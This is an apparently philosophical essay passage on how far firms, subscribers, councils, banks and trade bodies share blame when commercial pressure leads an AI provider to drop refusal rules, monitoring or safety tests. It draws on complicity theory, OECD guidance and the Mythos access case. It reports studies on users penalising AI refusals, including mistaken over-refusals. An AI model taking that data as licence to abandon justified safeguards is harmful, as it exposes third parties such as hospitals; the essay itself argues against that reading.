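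A large buyer will often find it hard to be certain that another customer would have obtained the same exception. An arms dealer may have dozens of competitors who could deliver the same weapons on the same day, but a provider that earns about a quarter of its revenue from five customers has few others whose requests would carry the same weight. The buyer also has to show that the other customer would have asked for the same thing. If that customer would have accepted monitoring that the buyer refused, its request would not have been a substitute for the buyer's.

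Gardner thinks the excuse usually fails even when the arms dealer's competitors would have made the deals if he hadn't. The dealer can't simply offset his deals against the ones he prevented, because he must answer for his own deals in a way that he needn't answer for theirs. He could justify his deals by the ones they prevented only if he made them for that purpose, so a dealer who was after the money can't use that justification. Gardner applies the same reasoning to accomplices whose help the principal didn't need.

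A consequentialist can correctly object that the firm's reasons make no difference to the hospital, which faces the same danger whoever writes. This is why C should take the rival into account. Gardner's argument is about how the firm can justify its conduct, and it is persuasive on that question. A firm that wrote to save its engineers time, without considering the rival, cannot claim that it wrote because the rival would have.

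Some firms could use the defence honestly. A bank might learn that a rival is about to ask the provider to remove both the refusal rule and the monitoring. The bank might then ask first for a narrow, monitored exception, hoping the provider will grant that and refuse the rival. The rival's plan would be part of the bank's reason for asking, and the bank's request might even lower the expected harm.

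### Three letters when one was enough

The measure produces its strangest result when several firms ask at once. Suppose three large firms write in the same week, and any one letter is enough to raise the probability from 0.50 to 0.70, with the other two adding nothing. No single letter is pivotal, because the probability would still be 0.70 without it. Δp and C are therefore both zero for each firm, although the three letters together add 200 units of expected harm.

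Judges have faced the same problem in cases of group violence. If several people attack a victim, the outcome might have been the same without any one of them, so they could all be acquitted under a but-for test. Dyson quotes the Court of Appeal in *R v Mendez* (2010) giving this as a reason not to apply the test to assistance and encouragement.

Gardner favours an analysis of causation that combines necessity with sufficiency. On one familiar version, something contributes to a result if it belongs to a set of conditions that was enough for the result and would not have been enough without it. The first firm's letter and the ordinary demand are enough to bring the probability to 0.70 without the other two letters, but the ordinary demand alone is not. The same is true of each of the other letters, so all three firms contributed even though none was pivotal.

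This test shows that a firm contributed but not how much. The harm a firm should have expected to add depends on what it believed when it wrote, and it probably didn't know what the other two would do. If it thought each had an even, independent chance of writing, there was a one in four chance that neither would write and its own letter would make the difference. Its expected contribution was then a quarter of 200, or 50 units. If it had no reason to expect any other letters, its expected contribution was the full 200.

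If a firm knows that the other two have already written, the calculated effect of its own letter is zero. It should be slow to assume that it can therefore safely join in, because three complaints from large customers are likely to worry a sales department more than two. If the third letter raises the probability from 0.70 to just 0.73, it adds 30 units. Even if the letter adds nothing, the firm can still be at fault for backing a request that it knows to be dangerous, and the earlier letters don't justify its own unless they were part of its reason for writing.

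The three firms might also have coordinated their letters so that the provider couldn't dismiss any one of them as a lone complaint. It would then be natural to assess the joint plan, which added 200 units. A firm that helped arrange the other two letters can't reasonably cite them as proof that its own was unnecessary.

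## How ordinary purchases add up

Subscribers don't usually tell a provider what they want, so it has to infer this from what they click, how long they stay and whether they keep paying.

### From one refusal to a product decision

The pressure starts in a single conversation, when the model refuses the subscriber's question and she either tries again or closes the window. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, estimated how often a refusal makes people stop. This is hard to measure because people who meet refusals tend to ask riskier questions, and they may send fewer messages whatever the model replies. But chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared those conversations to get a rough estimate of the refusal's own effect.

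Kireyev applied the method to public logs of conversations with 15 models. Some models appeared in two groups of users, and 13 of the 19 combinations of model and user group had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of these, a refusal reduced the share of users who sent another message by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points. In the other six, it had no clear effect. For one model, Koala-13b, the raw gap between users who were refused and users who were answered was 21 points, but it shrank to about three once Kireyev allowed for what they had asked. In one group of GPT-3.5 users, 78% of the written replies to a refusal repeated or escalated the request.

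The models are old, their users were often enthusiasts and testers, and leaving a conversation is not the same as cancelling an account. Still, the method can help a provider find out whether refusals drive customers away, even though departing customers may not explain why they leave, as Hirschman noted. It needs only the provider's own logs and costs about 30 cents per 1,000 conversations.

Ratings are another source of pressure. On the website Chatbot Arena, users type a prompt, see answers from two models and pick the better one or declare a tie. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 of these contests, leaving out longer conversations so that each vote concerned a single pair of answers. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a program that sorted the rest. The program separated ethical refusals, where the model cites safety,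 law or propriety, from technical ones, where it lacks the information or ability to answer.

Ordinary answers won 36% of their contests. Technical refusals won 16%, and ethical refusals won 8%, or 4% when the other model gave an ordinary answer. After Pasch controlled for answer length and differences between the models, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points and a technical one by 21. Answers that voiced an ethical concern but attempted the task did far better than refusals.

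Users voted for refusals slightly more often when the refusal had an obvious justification. Of the prompts that drew ethical refusals, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 30% as potentially harmful. Refusals won 11% of the time on those prompts and 7% on the rest, which included jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Much of the pressure against refusing therefore comes from refusals that may well have been mistakes. But even on flagged prompts, refusals lost about four times as often as they won, so a provider that followed the votes would weaken good safeguards along with bad ones.

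People also dislike refusals that have nothing to do with safety. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 Americans 18 answers each. Some were correct and some false, and most participants also saw a few in which the AI said it was unable to answer, with or without a reason. Participants liked the correct answers best and the refusals least, below even the false answers, which they rated as less accurate than the correct ones. On a five-point scale, unexplained refusals scored about 1.2. A short explanation raised this to 1.9 when refusals were rare but made no clear difference when they were frequent.

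A provider would be wrong, then, to count every low rating as an objection to a safeguard. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how people react to different kinds of refusal, asked participants to judge how ethically appropriate each reply was. The way the model responded explained about 22% of the variation in their judgements, while whether the user meant harm explained almost none. A provider can therefore learn little from such ratings about whether a refusal protected anyone.

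Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used votes from the same website to model how refusals affect market share. They found that commercial models gave better answers but refused more, which let weaker open-source models compete for users with risky prompts. If every model had to follow the same policy, the commercial models could gain market share. A provider thinking of relaxing its rules can therefore expect to attract some customers as well as lose fewer.

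Subscribers' individual decisions reach the people who set the rules as a revenue figure. If 50,000 of the million subscribers leave in a month, the provider loses $1 million a month. Even if its managers blame the refusals, they could keep the rule, correct the mistaken refusals and explain the others better, since Pasch found that longer ethical refusals won more often.

### The purchase that makes no difference

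The subscriber can say that her twenty dollars changed nothing, because the provider would almost certainly have made the same decision if she alone had not subscribed. Each of the other 999,999 subscribers can say the same, yet together they made the provider much more likely to drop the rule.

The puzzle is especially awkward for consequentialists, who judge an act by its results. They want to criticise the purchases for their effects, but no single purchase seems to have any. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, takes up the problem on their behalf, using the example of someone buying a factory-farmed chicken. The butcher orders a new crate only after selling about 25 chickens. Most purchases therefore make no difference, but occasionally one triggers an order for 25 more.

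A customer who doesn't know how many chickens the butcher has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order of 25 more. Her expected effect is 1/25 × 25, or one chicken. The size of the crate doesn't matter, because a crate of T chickens gives her a 1 in T chance of affecting T chickens. Kagan concludes that she shouldn't buy a chicken if its suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating it.

Kagan then corrects a simplification. If the butcher sells exactly 50 chickens in a day, all 50 customers made a difference, because he would have ordered one crate fewer if any one of them hadn't bought a chicken. If he sells 67, none of them did, not even the person who bought the fiftieth. Each customer therefore risks being part of a group just large enough to trigger another crate order. She can't know in advance whether she will be, so she still has to consider the chance that her purchase will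 make a difference.

The reply works only where a single act could trigger a larger harm. Kagan treats separately the cases where each act adds an imperceptible amount to a harm, like a factory whose smoke adds one invisible particle to a grey sky. Dropping a refusal rule is more like ordering a crate, because at some point the provider decides to do it. Loosening a filter gradually involves several smaller decisions. Each does less harm, but the subscriber has more chances of triggering one, so the gradual change doesn't excuse her.

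### Slack

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, thinks that Kagan's arithmetic leaves out what we know about real businesses. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts each month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and lets a neighbour burn the rest. He will print 25,000 next month only if he sells more than 18,000 this month. A customer who knows Richard's sales record knows that her purchase has almost no chance of being sale number 18,001, the one that would cross the threshold and add 5,000 shirts. Her expected effect is therefore close to zero, although Kagan's reasoning seems to imply that it is about one shirt.

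Budolfson believes meat is similar. Shops and wholesalers always have some meat that goes out of date, and farmers decide how many cattle to raise mainly based on their land, their finances and the price of feed. Even a small amount of slack at each stage, if it is reliably there, absorbs a single purchase before the farmer could notice it.

The blog post *when is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) replies that the strongest arguments of this kind prove less than they seem to. If slack gives one person no reason to change what she buys, it may give the group no reason either. For example, when Richard is selling 16,000 shirts, 500 extra customers make no more difference than one, so they do no collective harm for which each of them escapes blame. The original puzzle returns only if enough people might buy to take sales past 18,000. If that is a real possibility, any one of those customers could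 be the one who takes sales past that number.

I don't expect either side to be right about every product, and the argument is easier to settle one market at a time.

### Which assumptions fit a subscription

An AI subscriber pays the provider directly, with no butcher or wholesaler in between, so if she cancels, the provider receives twenty dollars less that month. Budolfson argued that if a purchase makes no difference to a factory farm's revenue, the buyer can't be complicit by benefiting the farm. The subscriber can't use that defence, because her payment does increase the provider's revenue, even if only slightly.

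The slack comes later, when managers read the figures. Nobody relaxes a rule because 41,208 people cancelled instead of 41,207. But this vagueness is different from Richard's unsold shirts. If managers become more worried as the number rises, then over some range extra cancellations must make them more likely to act, and one more may raise that likelihood very slightly. Kagan allows for this too, since his butcher might order a new crate after selling around 25 chickens.

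Budolfson's argument applies only if the subscriber has reason to think the provider is far from changing the rule. A provider that is short of computing power may have customers waiting to take her place, so it would lose no revenue if she left. Another may have promised a regulator to keep the rule for another year. In either case, her choice is probably as unlikely to make a difference as buying one of Richard's shirts. But if the financial press reports that managers will relax the rule unless losses stop this quarter, she has reason to think the provider is close to changing it.

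Most subscribers know none of this. They are more like Kagan's customer, who can't see how many chickens the butcher has sold, than someone who has studied Richard's accounts.

### The ordinary buyer's figures

The earlier measure of a request, the rise in probability multiplied by the expected harm, can be applied to the subscribers too. With no pressure from them, let the probability that the provider drops the rule be 0.10. Demand from all one million raises it to 0.50, the level at which the firm's letter arrived. The expected harm, H, is again 1,000 units, so together the subscribers add

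(0.50 − 0.10) × 1,000 = 400 units,

which is an average of 0.0004 units each. The firm's letter added 200. The subscribers together therefore do twice as much as the firm, while the average subscriber does 500,000 times less.

Kagan would object to treating 0.0004 as the subscriber's effect merely because it is her share of the total. He rejects dividing a bad result equally among everyone who took part, because belonging to a group that does harm doesn't show that your own act did any. The average is a fair estimate of her effect only under certain conditions.

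If each additional subscriber raises the probability by the same amount, each adds 0.0004 units, no matter how many others there are. Real managers are unlikely to respond so evenly. They might ignore the first 600,000 subscribers who prefer fewer refusals, become steadily more likely to drop the rule as the number rises to 700,000, and ignore any beyond that. The entire increase in probability, from 0.10 to 0.50, would then happen over 100,000 people. Each of them would add 0.40 / 100,000 × 1,000 = 0.004 units, ten times the average, while anyone who joined before or after them would add nothing.

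The average can still be right for a subscriber who doesn't know where the total stands. If she thinks it equally likely to be anywhere between zero and a million, she has a one in ten chance of joining during the stretch that matters, and 0.1 × 0.004 is again 0.0004. Kagan reasons this way. The average badly overstates her effect if she knows that the total is already 900,000, as Budolfson says, and understates it if she knows that the total is 650,000. The average also applies only if she is a typical customer, since an account that spends a thousand times as much will usually count for more.

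The dispute between Kagan and Budolfson matters a great deal for whether the likely results give the subscriber any reason not to subscribe, but much less for how she compares with the firm. Even at the worst moment she adds 0.004 units, 50,000 times less than the firm's 200. To match the letter's effect, she would need a one in five chance of changing the provider's decision.

A tiny share of a harm can still matter if the harm is big enough. If 1,000 units represent $10 million of damage, the firm's letter adds $2 million of expected damage and the average subscriber adds $4. She might reasonably think the better answers she gets are worth more than that, although the people who bear the risk never agreed to the exchange. If 1,000 units represent $10 billion, her share is $4,000, and getting better answers for twenty dollars a month no longer seems to justify it.

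### Helping without making a difference

On Kagan's account, the subscriber has a reason to hold back only if her purchase might make a difference. Budolfson thinks that people are often required to hold back even when their chance of making a difference is negligible, and that expected consequences can't explain why. The philosopher Julia Nefsky has proposed a different explanation. In a post about her research on the blog *Featured Philosop-her*, Nefsky (2016) describes a woman who votes for Hillary Clinton. The voter thinks of herself as making progress towards a Clinton victory, but she doesn't think her own vote will decide the election. If pressed, she may say instead that voting is a duty or a way of showing support. Nefsky thinks the voter's original thought was partly right.

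Nefsky holds that an act can help bring something about without making a difference to whether it happens. Fanciullo's *What Is the Point of Helping?*, which criticises this account, summarises it as the claim that such an act may still make a causal contribution that isn't superfluous. Roughly, your act is not superfluous if, when you act, the result might still fail to happen partly because too few people act as you do. For example, a vote for Clinton helps if she might still lose for lack of votes when you cast it, but a ballot that arrives after the count has finished doesn't help.

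The subscriber helps to get the rule dropped if she switches while the provider might still keep it because too few customers leave. She doesn't help if the provider has already decided, or would keep the rule no matter how many people left. On the same account, a customer who puts up with the refusals and stays may be helping to keep the rule, even though the provider would never notice if she left.

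The obvious difficulty is explaining why anyone should care about helping to endanger the hospital if the result will be the same either way. A subscriber who gives up a better product to avoid helping makes a real sacrifice, and the hospital is no safer for it. Nefsky can answer that if everybody reasons like this, the hospital ends up in danger and each of them had a part in putting it there. That seems right, but it doesn't establish how strong the reason to avoid helping is. As with the three firms whose letters were each enough, showing that someone contributed doesn't show how much. Nefsky's account can explain why the subscriber is more than a bystander, but it doesn't support the idea that she did as much as the firm.

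### Taking part in what a group does

Christopher Kutz goes further than Nefsky. In his book *Complicity* (2000), he argues that people can be accountable for a harm because they took part in it, whether or not they affected it. As Levine explains in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, this view conflicts with two common assumptions, that a person is accountable for a harm only if what she did made a difference to it, and only if she could have controlled whether it happened. Members of a large group that does something terrible can often truthfully say that they met neither condition.

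Kutz gives the example of a firing squad whose members know that one of their rifles holds a blank cartridge, but not which one. Each soldier can comfort himself with the thought that his own shot may have been harmless. Kutz thinks this is little comfort, because each soldier pulled the trigger as his part in an execution. On this view, a person's intention to do her part in a group's act links her to that act.

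This view is clearly attractive when the wrong belongs to the group as a whole. Lawson (2011), in *Individual Complicity in Collective Wrongdoing*, gives the example of genocide, which seems to involve a wrong beyond the sum of the separate murders. If no single participant is guilty of genocide, it is unclear whom to blame for it. Lawson starts from Kutz's principle but argues that it needs to be broader.

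The subscribers have no execution to take part in. Each wants better answers for herself, and most don't know or care what the others are doing. English judges would call this independent action to a similar end, and on Kutz's account, too, the subscribers lack an intention to do their part. Each subscriber does act jointly with the provider, but only in buying and selling access to a model, which doesn't include relaxing the rule some months later.

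The case would be different if 5,000 users agreed on a forum to cancel on the same day and stay away until the provider switched the safeguard off. A user who joined them would be taking part in a campaign against the safeguard. Her twenty dollars would have no more effect than an ordinary subscriber's, but if the campaign was wrong, Kutz's principle would implicate her because she had adopted the group's aim. This would be true even if 4,999 cancellations would have worked just as well.

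One could widen the principle to cover everyone whose choices push in the same direction. It would then apply to the subscribers, but also to the people who queued for the grocer's cheap bread and to almost everyone who buys anything. If unconnected buyers are to blame, it is better to look for the reason in what each of them knew and risked.

### What people do when no single choice decides

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) tested how people actually behave in such situations. Participants could either receive money and have a mouse killed, or give up the money and save the mouse. In the baseline version, each person decided alone about one mouse. In the main version, people decided at the same time in groups of eight, and if even one chose the money, all eight mice died.

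A significantly higher proportion of people chose the money in the groups. An earlier paper on the experiment, *Organizations, Diffused Pivotality and Immoral Outcomes* (2013), links this to how much people thought the result depended on them. It also reports that many more mice died in the group version. Part of that increase came from the rule itself. If each person had an even chance of choosing the money, about half the mice would die in the baseline, but all eight mice in a group would survive only once in 256 times, when nobody chose the money.

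A member of a group is pivotal only if the other seven all choose to save the mice. If she thinks each of them has an even chance of doing so, the probability that she is pivotal is 1 in 128. Taking the money then adds an expected one sixteenth of a mouse death, compared with one whole death when she decides alone, so a consequentialist might say that she was right to feel freer. But being one of eight lowers the expected harm only if she thinks the others are likely enough to take the money. If she thinks each of them has a 90% chance of choosing to save, the probability that she is pivotal is about 48%, and taking the money adds nearly four expected deaths.

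Like the people in the groups, each subscriber can tell herself that others will probably decide the outcome. Her position is also easier on the conscience, because she may never have heard of the rule and cannot get it dropped on her own. The people in the experiment knew exactly what would happen to the mice, and one person in a group could have all eight killed. If the results carry over, buyers who know about the danger will together put more pressure on a safeguard than they would if each had to decide alone whether to keep it.

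The firm is closer to the baseline, where people were more likely to give up the money. Its managers know that the provider may switch off the rule because of their letter, and they can't easily tell themselves that a crowd is making the decision.

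## Buyers who fall between the two

Unlike the subscriber, the firm made a request, and it also spends far more. Many buyers mix these features. Some spend heavily but never mention a safeguard, some ask for things that threaten a safeguard only indirectly, and some have someone else ask for them.

### The large account that says nothing

Suppose an online retailer pays the provider $1 million a month, as much as 50,000 subscribers pay together. It has never complained about a refusal. Every quarter its engineers compare the leading models and move the company's work to whichever one completes the most tasks, and a model that refuses completes fewer. The provider's sales team and rival providers know this. Unlike the insurer that read the risk report, the retailer doesn't know of any test the provider has cut short.

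If managers respond only to revenue, we can scale up the subscribers' figures. The average subscriber added 0.0004 units of expected harm, so the retailer adds

50,000 × 0.0004 = 20 units,

a tenth of the 200 that the firm's letter added.

The retailer's effect could be much larger or smaller than this average. In the uneven version of the example, only the subscribers between 600,000 and 700,000 added anything, at 0.004 units each. If the retailer joins when the total is 600,000, it covers half of that range and adds 50,000 × 0.004 = 200 units, as much as the letter. If it joins when the total is 750,000, it adds nothing.

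Other companies may also copy the retailer. If they bring business equal to another 100,000 subscribers, the average figure rises from 20 units to 60. Managers will probably pay more attention to losing the retailer's account than to 50,000 scattered cancellations, because they can call the retailer and ask why it left.

Providers do feel pressure of this kind. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company's safeguards against biological weapons are strict enough for biologists to joke about, and that rivals sometimes use this to sell against Anthropic. He was defending the company's record by listing decisions that had cost it money, so he had a reason to stress the cost. Still, salespeople would be unlikely to use the argument if no buyer cared. A large buyer who switches after hearing it hasn't asked Anthropic for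 anything, but both companies can see why the buyer may have switched.

### Four questions

Four questions help to place a buyer between the firm and the subscriber:

1. Did the buyer address the provider? A hint to an account manager counts, but an article in a trade magazine doesn't.
2. Was the message specific enough for the provider to know what to change?
3. Was the buyer aiming at the safeguard? It was if it would have been dissatisfied with a provider that met all its other wishes but kept the safeguard.
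4. Did the buyer have leverage, such as business it could withdraw, that would make a refusal costly?

If the answer to the first three questions is yes, the buyer has solicited a safeguard exception. Leverage affects how likely the provider is to agree. A small customer who emails a request to switch off a rule is soliciting an exception, even if nobody at the provider will take much notice. The retailer is not soliciting one, although it has plenty of leverage.

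| Buyer | Addressed the provider? | Specific? | Aimed at the safeguard? | Leverage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm that wrote the letter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Twenty-dollar subscriber | No | No | No | Hardly any |
| Silent large account | No | No | No | Yes |
| Tender that scores speed | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tender that scores low refusal rates | Yes | Yes | Depends on the prompts | Yes |
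| Contract with a fixed delivery date | Yes | Yes, about the date | Only if the buyer knows the tests won't fit | Yes |
| Joint letter | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes, together |
| Public campaign | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes | Depends on its size |
| Trade association's request | Yes, for its members | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| User of an exception that another buyer obtained | No | No | Yes | Varies |

The answers in the lower half of the table need some explanation.

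### Tenders and delivery dates

A city council wants an AI model for 30,000 staff. It invites providers to bid and tells them it will award 60 points for price, 25 for speed and 15 for a low refusal rate.

A provider can earn the points for speed by using better hardware. It might switch off a slow filter instead, but the council didn't ask for that and would be just as happy with the hardware. What the points for refusals reward depends on how the council measures refusals. If it tests the models on ordinary council work, such as letters about housing benefit, a provider can gain points by correcting mistaken refusals. If it counts every refusal, including refusals to write attack code, a provider loses points for keeping a good safeguard. The council could avoid this by also testing some harmful prompts and deducting points when a model answers them.

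The council might say that it is only choosing among products, as the subscriber does, and that it publishes its criteria to be fair to the bidders. This is a good answer if each provider has to offer a model already on sale. It is weaker if the bidders have three months to adjust their models, because they can then learn from the scoring sheet which adjustments the council will pay for.

A delivery date can become a request for a safeguard exception after the buyer has signed the contract. Suppose a bank agrees to take the provider's next model on September 1, with a penalty for every week of delay. The schedule leaves room for the full eight weeks of cyberattack tests, so the bank hasn't asked for anything wrong. In August the tests turn up a problem, and the provider wants four more weeks. If the bank insists on the original date, knowing that the provider would have to abandon the tests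 to meet it, the bank is asking the provider to abandon them.

The bank can fairly reply that the provider made a promise. But it can take the penalty as compensation and wait for the model, rather than demand it before the provider finishes testing it. The penalty would still put some pressure on the provider. A clause suspending the penalty during safety testing would remove most of that pressure, at some cost to the bank.

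### Letting someone else ask

A company that signs a joint letter has made the request just as if it had written alone. It can't say that it only lent its name, because the names give the letter its influence.

Whether a public campaign is a request depends on whether it asks a provider for something in particular. A thousand people who post online that AI models are too preachy haven't done that. They would be making a request if they published an open letter calling on one provider to drop its rule against attack code by the end of the month, even though anyone could read it.

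When a trade association requests an exception, some members can have solicited it while others did not. Suppose an association of 200 insurers asks the provider to switch off abuse monitoring for all of them. The board members who approved the text solicited the exception, much as a firm would if it hired a consultant to write its letter. Insurers that voted against the request, or that joined for the annual conference and never saw the draft, did not solicit it.

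Other members are harder to classify. Some read the draft, liked it, and kept quiet so that the association would take any criticism. They didn't write to the provider, but they knowingly let the association use their business as leverage. A member that objected could tell the provider that the association wasn't speaking for it.

If the provider agrees, an insurer that voted against the request may still switch off its own monitoring. That choice comes too late to influence the provider's decision, but it gives thieves one more unmonitored account. If the provider counts users when deciding whether to renew the exception, the insurer also helps keep it in place. This is a separate wrong from requesting the exception, just as knowingly buying stolen goods is a separate wrong from stealing them.

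The four questions sort buyers by their part in the provider's decision. They don't cover the harm a buyer can do with the product or whether a request was justified. The security researcher with the hospital's permission, for example, made a specific request to the provider about its safeguard and did nothing wrong.

### Who asked for Mythos

The best-documented requests for early access to a model held back on safety grounds concern Anthropic's Mythos models. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to the partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software, and about 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. This limit was a safeguard, because British government testers had found the model "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any they had assessed before.

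Banks were eager to get access to Anthropic's Mythos. *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks* (Sims, Azhar and Bautzer, 2026) reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley already had access, while senior banking and regulatory sources in Europe knew of no European institution that did. Some banks without access questioned whether more organisations should have it and whether JPMorgan had gained an advantage. A source expected somebody to raise the matter with the US Treasury. Deutsche Bank's chief executive, Christian Sewing, said that everyone was trying to get access but that he thought it right to limit it for now. A German banking association planned to discuss the issue.

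Wider access followed in stages. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) quoted Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK and northern Europe, on engagement from British chief executives. Ten days later, a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail, *Anthropic to offer Mythos AI access to European banks soon* (2026), said that European and UK banks would get the model after checks that the rollout was secure. On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, once each had met Anthropic's security requirements. It added that a general release would need much stronger safeguards, which no developer Anthropic knew of had yet built.

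Later in June, the US government used export controls to suspend all access to the next version, Mythos 5, and its general counterpart, Fable 5. The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) reported that the government then allowed more than 100 companies and institutions to have Mythos 5. For a time, a bank's access depended on the government as well as on Anthropic.

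In October, Amodei said Anthropic had had models of this class since February but made them generally available only in June, once it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. He said the company had probably given up much of a several-month lead. Mythos itself remained restricted to vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

None of these accounts describes a buyer asking Anthropic to release Mythos to everyone or to drop a security check. Buyers may have made such requests in private, but the public record of the case includes eager applicants and no buyer who solicited an exception as clearly as the firm did.

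Banks that applied for access addressed the provider and named the model they wanted, and some had considerable leverage. But they were asking to join a vetted group and accepting the vetting, which is different from asking the provider to abolish the group. The banks that questioned the limit itself came closer to targeting the safeguard, but the reported plan was to raise the matter with the Treasury, and part of the complaint was about fair competition with JPMorgan. Sewing's comment shows that a buyer can want access for itself and still support the limit.

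It is also unclear whether the banks changed Anthropic's plans, because the company had its own reason for giving more defenders access. It expected many other developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and thought they might release them without safeguards, so organisations needed to find and fix their own flaws before then.

### Causing, contributing and being linked

Clothing brands have faced a similar problem for decades, because their orders can lead factories to overwork people. The United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights divide such cases into three levels, which the UN explained in a 2012 guide. A company causes a harm if its own activities do the damage, for instance by exposing its factory workers to hazards without safety equipment. It contributes if its activities help to produce the harm, directly or through someone else. It is directly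 linked if it did neither, but a business partner caused a harm connected to the company's products, services or operations. The guide's example of a link is a clothes retailer whose supplier breaks its contract by sending embroidery out to child labourers.

One of the guide's examples of an alleged contribution is a buyer that changes its requirements "at the eleventh hour" without changing the deadline or the price, so the supplier can deliver only by breaching labour standards. The bank that insists on September 1 is in much the same position, except that the standards at risk concern safety tests rather than working hours.

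The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses the same three levels. Under its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, published in February 2026, a company contributes to a harm if its activities combine with those of others to cause it, or if they "cause, facilitate or incentivise another entity to cause an adverse impact". The contribution must be substantial, not minor or trivial.

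A buyer can incentivise something without asking for it. A council that rewards every drop in the refusal rate could contribute to a harm even if a criminal court would find that it hadn't solicited anything.

The OECD's general guidance from 2018 explains how to judge whether a company's contribution to harm is substantial. The company should consider how much it raised the risk, how foreseeable the harm was, and whether it did anything to reduce the danger. A business relationship alone is not enough. In one example, a retailer sets a delivery time it knows is too short and restricts subcontracting, which makes excessive overtime likely at the factory. In another, an investor on the board of a steel plant votes against expensive equipment for treating run-off, and the plant pollutes a community's drinking water. The investor resembles the firm that wrote the letter because it encourages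 the plant to do without equipment that protects people outside the business.

The AI case has an extra step. If a thief uses the firm's account to attack a hospital, the thief causes the harm and the provider at most contributes to it. The OECD treats a similar seller this way in a scenario where a company sells workplace surveillance software with too few safeguards to a customer known for breaking labour law. The firm gave only the provider a reason to act, so it didn't exactly incentivise the thief. It can still fall under the first half of the definition, because its letter combined with the provider's decision and the thief's attack. But each extra step makes it harder to show that the firm's contribution was substantial.

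The subscriber's 0.0004 units look trivial, and the OECD wrote its guidance for companies. The retailer's 20 units are harder to judge because the OECD gives no number for "substantial". If 20 is too few to qualify, the retailer may still be directly linked to the harm because it runs its business on the provider's model. That link is debatable, since in the OECD's example a company's products contain cobalt that children mined, whereas the attack on the hospital has nothing to do with the retailer's use of the model.

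A company's position on the scale can change. In another OECD scenario, a company buys medical images to train an AI system that detects skin cancer. The supplier's workers label distressing pictures without psychological support, and many report that their mental health has suffered. At first the buyer is only linked to the harm, but it may come to contribute to it if it keeps buying and does nothing about the problem. By the same reasoning, the retailer could move up the scale if it learned that the provider was weakening safeguards to keep the retailer's business, and carried on as before. The OECD is stricter on this point than American courts, which often don't hold companies liable when they knew about their customers' wrongdoing but did nothing to encourage it.

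The scale is mainly used to decide what a company should do next. A company that causes or contributes to a harm should stop doing so and help repair the harm. One that is only linked to the harm should use its influence on whoever caused it, but under the UN guide it isn't responsible for the harm itself. The scale doesn't account for purpose separately, so a buyer who wanted the safeguard gone and a buyer who carelessly rewarded its removal could both count as contributing, though most people would think worse of the first.

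### What the OECD expects of companies that use AI

The AI guidance is based on principles the OECD describes as voluntary. It covers suppliers of inputs such as data and hardware, developers of AI systems, and companies that use those systems. OECD Watch's *New OECD due diligence guidance for responsible AI* gives banks, manufacturers, hospitals and universities as examples of users, so the guidance applies to many of the customers who might ask for an exception.

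The OECD expects a user to find out where it relies on AI and which companies supply that AI. If the risk is low, the user may not need to do more. If a developer looks high-risk, the user should ask it directly which dangers it has identified, what it is doing about them and by when, and how it checks the results. If the developer won't give enough detail, the user can consult outside assessments, such as safety ratings, and keep asking.

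In one short passage on purchasing, the OECD asks all three groups to look for and address ways in which their own business practices make it harder for suppliers and others to act responsibly. It names purchasing practices "when acquiring algorithms, datasets, software or hardware". The OECD doesn't mention refusal rates or release dates in this passage, but the council's scoring sheet and the bank's penalty clause seem to be good examples of such practices.

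The OECD also wants buyers to use their leverage to reduce risks. A buyer can write its expectations into the contract, tie future orders to the developer's conduct, or warn that it may end the relationship. Buyers can also act together, as long as they respect competition law. The OECD regards ending the relationship as a last resort and accepts that it may be impossible, since only a few companies develop general-purpose AI.

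On this view, a large buyer can fall short by saying nothing. The retailer's $1 million a month gives it influence over the provider, but it has never used that influence to ask the provider to keep a safeguard. It might answer that it sells shoes and can't judge whether a cyberattack test is necessary. That is a fair reason not to prescribe particular tests, but a weak reason not to ask whether the provider completed the ones it had promised.

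The American Bar Association's model contract clauses for international supply chains put part of this responsibility into the contract. Older supply contracts often placed all the duties on the supplier, but the 2021 version of the clauses also commits the buyer to responsible purchasing and requires both sides to consider the effect on human rights before they change an order. If the buyer's own breach contributed to a harm, the buyer must take part in the remedy.

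The drafters wrote the clauses with factory workers in mind, but a lawyer could adapt them to the bank's contract. The provider would owe no penalty for a delay that its safety tests required. If the bank pressed for the model before the tests were complete, the bank would have to help pay for any harm that followed.

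## Three customers who pressed for a safety exception

A bank may want an AI model before the provider has finished testing it. The bank can ask for early access, offer more money, threaten to leave, or threaten to harm the provider in a way unrelated to their contract. The harder it presses, the more blame it bears, and at some point the provider begins to have an excuse. NASA, Southwest Airlines and the Pentagon have each pressured a supplier over its safety decisions, in very different ways.

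### From asking to coercing

If the firm simply asks the provider to switch off the refusal rule for its account, the provider loses nothing by saying no. The firm is responsible for proposing a bad idea, but the provider has no excuse for agreeing to it.

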